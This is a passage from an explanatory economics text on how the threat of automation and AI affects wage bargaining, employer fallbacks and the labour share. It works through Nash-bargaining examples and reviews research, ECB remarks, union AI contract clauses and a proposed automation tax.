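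Automation could matter a great deal in strikes. By Cramton and Tracy's formula, a month's stock of goods hardly helps an employer, but software that does some of the strikers' work doesn't run out. Canada's new federal rules restrict which people may do strikers' work, so they apparently wouldn't stop an employer from using software instead.

### A robot as the other candidate

Leduc and Liu (2024) added the threat of automation to a search model of the labour market. *Robots or Workers?* is an early version of the work in which each firm chooses between hiring a worker and adopting a robot. In the standard model, an empty post is worth nothing to the employer. The option to automate makes it more valuable, so the employer has less to lose if talks with a jobseeker fail, which lowers the wage. Leduc and Liu call this a loss of bargaining power for workers, though it comes from the employer's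 better fallback and doesn't require a smaller β.

In their model, the threat of automation is stronger in a boom. Suppose a boom raises the output of the job in the running example from 1,000 to 1,100, and the worker's fallback stays at 400. If automating the job would earn the employer 200 in normal times and 250 in the boom, Nash's formula with equal weights gives these results:

| | Wage in normal times | Wage in the boom | Employer's profit in normal times | Employer's profit in the boom |
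|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 700 | 750 | 300 | 350 |
| Option to automate | 600 | 625 | 400 | 475 |

The threat halves the worker's raise in the boom, from 50 to 25. The employer's profit from hiring her rises by 75 instead of 50, which gives it more reason to recruit in good times and to cut back when they end. Employers also have more reason to open vacancies because each one is worth more. This could help jobseekers find work sooner, partly making up for the lower wage, but some of those vacancies may be filled by robots.

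Leduc and Liu conclude that this mechanism is quantitatively important in explaining why unemployment and vacancies fluctuate so much more than real wages. Hall and Milgrom explained the same pattern by workers' steady threat to delay, rather than by a threat from employers that gets stronger in good times. Both explanations can produce large swings in unemployment, so we can't tell from those swings alone which is right.

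Automation may also affect wages over longer periods. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) concluded that automation had contributed substantially to the fall in the labour share over the previous 20 years. In its account, automation raised productivity while the threat of replacement held wages back, much as in the third row of the first table. Stansbury and Summers gave technology a smaller role.

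### Has the threat lowered wages?

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) used American survey data and an index of how easily different jobs could be automated. Arnoud found that the threat of automation lowers wages, even if employers don't adopt the technology, and reduces the extra pay workers get for experience in an occupation. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, which would hold down pay as well.

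Arnoud found a larger effect in labour markets with stronger unions. This follows from the wage formula, in which a better fallback for the employer lowers wages more when workers' share of the surplus is larger.

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, studied German manufacturing and found almost the reverse of Arnoud's result. Workers at an average manufacturer received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. In areas of East Germany where unions were weaker, exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs.

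The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right. A strong union's members have more to lose when the employer's fallback improves, but the union may also be better able to stop the employer from using the threat. Byambasuren also links the German result to the difficulty of finding work elsewhere. By the same formula, that difficulty hurts workers with little bargaining power most.

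These studies cover robots and automation in general, and the evidence on AI is less clear. An analysis republished by EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce in New York, found that the risk of replacement by AI had no significant effect on US wage growth after 2019. This is some evidence against a large fall in wages, but it can't rule out that employers' threat to automate has become stronger. In the first table, the worker earns 700 both before AI and after the employer gains the option to automate. Without that option she would have earned 800, but researchers who look only at wages would miss the difference.

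Employment data have a similar weakness, because stable employment doesn't show that the threat of automation has no effect. An employer that uses the threat to hold down pay has less reason to carry it out. The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* reports that a 2025 European Central Bank (ECB) survey of 3,500 European companies found no significant difference in job creation and destruction between companies that used AI and those that did not. For young workers, Leigh describes the evidence as mixed. American payroll data show signs of a slowdown in hiring for jobs exposed to AI, while studies from Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is the cause.

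Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, propose better monitoring. Participants in a Brussels workshop gave priority to tracking vacancies for junior staff, the labour share, AI use in each occupation and changes in how firms are organised. Fewer junior vacancies would suggest that young workers' fallbacks are getting worse. The labour share is harder to interpret, because it can fall even when AI only makes workers more productive. Goodger and Wierzbicka also want researchers to have access to AI companies' data, which would let them check what employers say about their use of AI.

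### What the ECB's chief economist said

Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, connected AI with wage bargaining in a speech in Dublin in October 2026. According to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report, Lane said that inflation was twice the ECB's 2% target but wages had not risen to catch up. He suggested that low hiring might be holding wages back by making it harder for workers to demand compensation for higher prices. He also said that AI had not yet changed labour market trends.

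He conjectured that AI's potential to replace certain kinds of workers could weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce labour's share of income. WinFuture overstated his remarks in its headline that AI weakens workers and makes salaries stagnate. Low hiring is enough to explain a weaker bargaining position, since it worsens workers' fallback options whether or not AI is the cause.

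In a speech in Rome in July 2026, published by the ECB, Lane distinguished two ways AI could raise production. If AI makes workers more productive, their incomes rise by an amount that depends on their bargaining power and labour market institutions. If it makes capital more productive, the gains go to the owners of capital.

### Is technology the wrong thing to worry about?

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that AI distracts from the real causes of slow wage growth. They blame policy decisions that gave employers far more power than typical workers, and point to the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They conclude that the best AI policy for workers would be to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

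Nash's formula supports part of this argument. With an output of 1,200 and fallbacks of 400 for the worker and 200 for the firm, a worker with a bargaining weight of 0.5 still earns 700, while one with a weight of 0.1 earns 460.

But automation also limits what stronger bargaining or a minimum wage can achieve. If the employer could make 700 a week by automating the job, it would replace the worker as soon as her wage went above 500. If automation were worth only 200, it would accept a wage of up to 1,000. Bivens and Zipperer may well be right about the causes of slow wage growth in past decades, but we can't infer from that how much AI will matter as it becomes able to do more jobs.

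### Putting AI in the contract

A union can try to restrict the employer's use of AI as well as bargain over pay. The Writers Guild of America did so in its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, after a strike of almost five months. Under the agreement, studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. AI-generated text could not reduce a writer's credit. The monetary value of these clauses is hard to estimate because the same agreement also raised writers' pay.

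In the running example, the worker's pay depends on the details of such a clause. With both kinds of AI available, she earns 700. A clause that kept AI out of the job entirely would leave her pay at 700, because output would return to 1,000 and the employer's fallback to zero. A clause that let AI assist her but not replace her would raise her pay to 800. It would also cut the employer's profit from 500 to 400, so the union might have to give up something else to get it.

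The clause could also lose much of its value when the contract expires. If the employer can then use AI to get through a strike, the next agreement will reflect that threat.

European unions want collective agreements to play a larger part in how companies introduce AI. In the European Trade Union Confederation's *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe's jobs*, general secretary Esther Lynch calls for investment in training and work organisation, and argues that corporate decision-makers should not manage the change alone.

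### Losses that firms impose on each other

Even a good agreement between a firm and its workers may ignore the harm that automation does to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one such harm. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, so the firm's competitors lose some sales.

Suppose five identical firms pay 1,000 a week for each job, and AI could do the work for 300. Replaced workers recover half of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the firms' products. Replacing one worker then saves the firm 700 a week but reduces the industry's sales by 250. The firms share sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only 50 in sales, and its four competitors lose the other 200.

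Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into each further job rises steadily from zero for the first job to 1,000 for the last. A firm acting alone automates until this cost reaches 700 − 50, or 650, which happens at 65% of jobs. If the five firms decided together to maximise their joint profit, they would stop when the cost reached 700 − 250, or 450, which happens at 45% of jobs.

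For each original job, automation adds about 101 to a firm's profit if all five firms stop at 45% automation, but only 81 if they all go on to 65%. But 65% is the most profitable choice for each firm whatever the others do, so each has a reason to break a voluntary agreement to stop at 45%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore conclude that bargaining among the firms can't solve the problem without outside enforcement.

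The bargaining argument concerns agreements between firms, but we can apply the same model to a firm and its own workers. Each replaced worker loses 500, after counting what she recovers. If the firm and its workers chose the level of automation that maximized their combined income, they would count that loss too.

| Who decides on automation | Losses they count for each job replaced | Share of jobs automated |
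|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 50 | 65% |
| All five firms together | 250 | 45% |
| Each firm with its own workers | 550 | 15% |
| All five firms with all their workers | 750 | None |

Bargaining within each firm makes a large difference in this example, but it does not account for the 200 that competitors lose. The firm and its workers would also have to bargain over automation itself. If a union negotiated only the wage and raised it to 1,100, replacing workers would save more money, and each firm would automate about 75% of its jobs instead of 65%.

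Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the loss each firm imposes on its competitors. In the example, a tax of 200 on each automated job would reduce automation from 65% to 45%. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would help replaced workers recover more of their income. This would reduce both the loss in sales and the tax needed to correct it.

The size of the problem depends on how much income replaced workers lose. If they quickly found other jobs at the same pay, the industry's sales wouldn't fall and the tax would have nothing to correct. The ECB's survey shows little sign of large job losses so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to individual companies that have made severe cuts, such as Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those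 jobs unnecessary.

An agreement between a union and all the employers in an industry could take account of the losses that a firm's automation causes both workers and competing firms. It would have to be legally binding, because each firm would still gain by automating more than the agreement allowed. It might be harder to enforce than an industry-wide minimum wage, since an inspector can check a payslip more easily than whether software has replaced someone. If the agreement covered only one country, firms abroad could keep automating and undercut the firms that complied.
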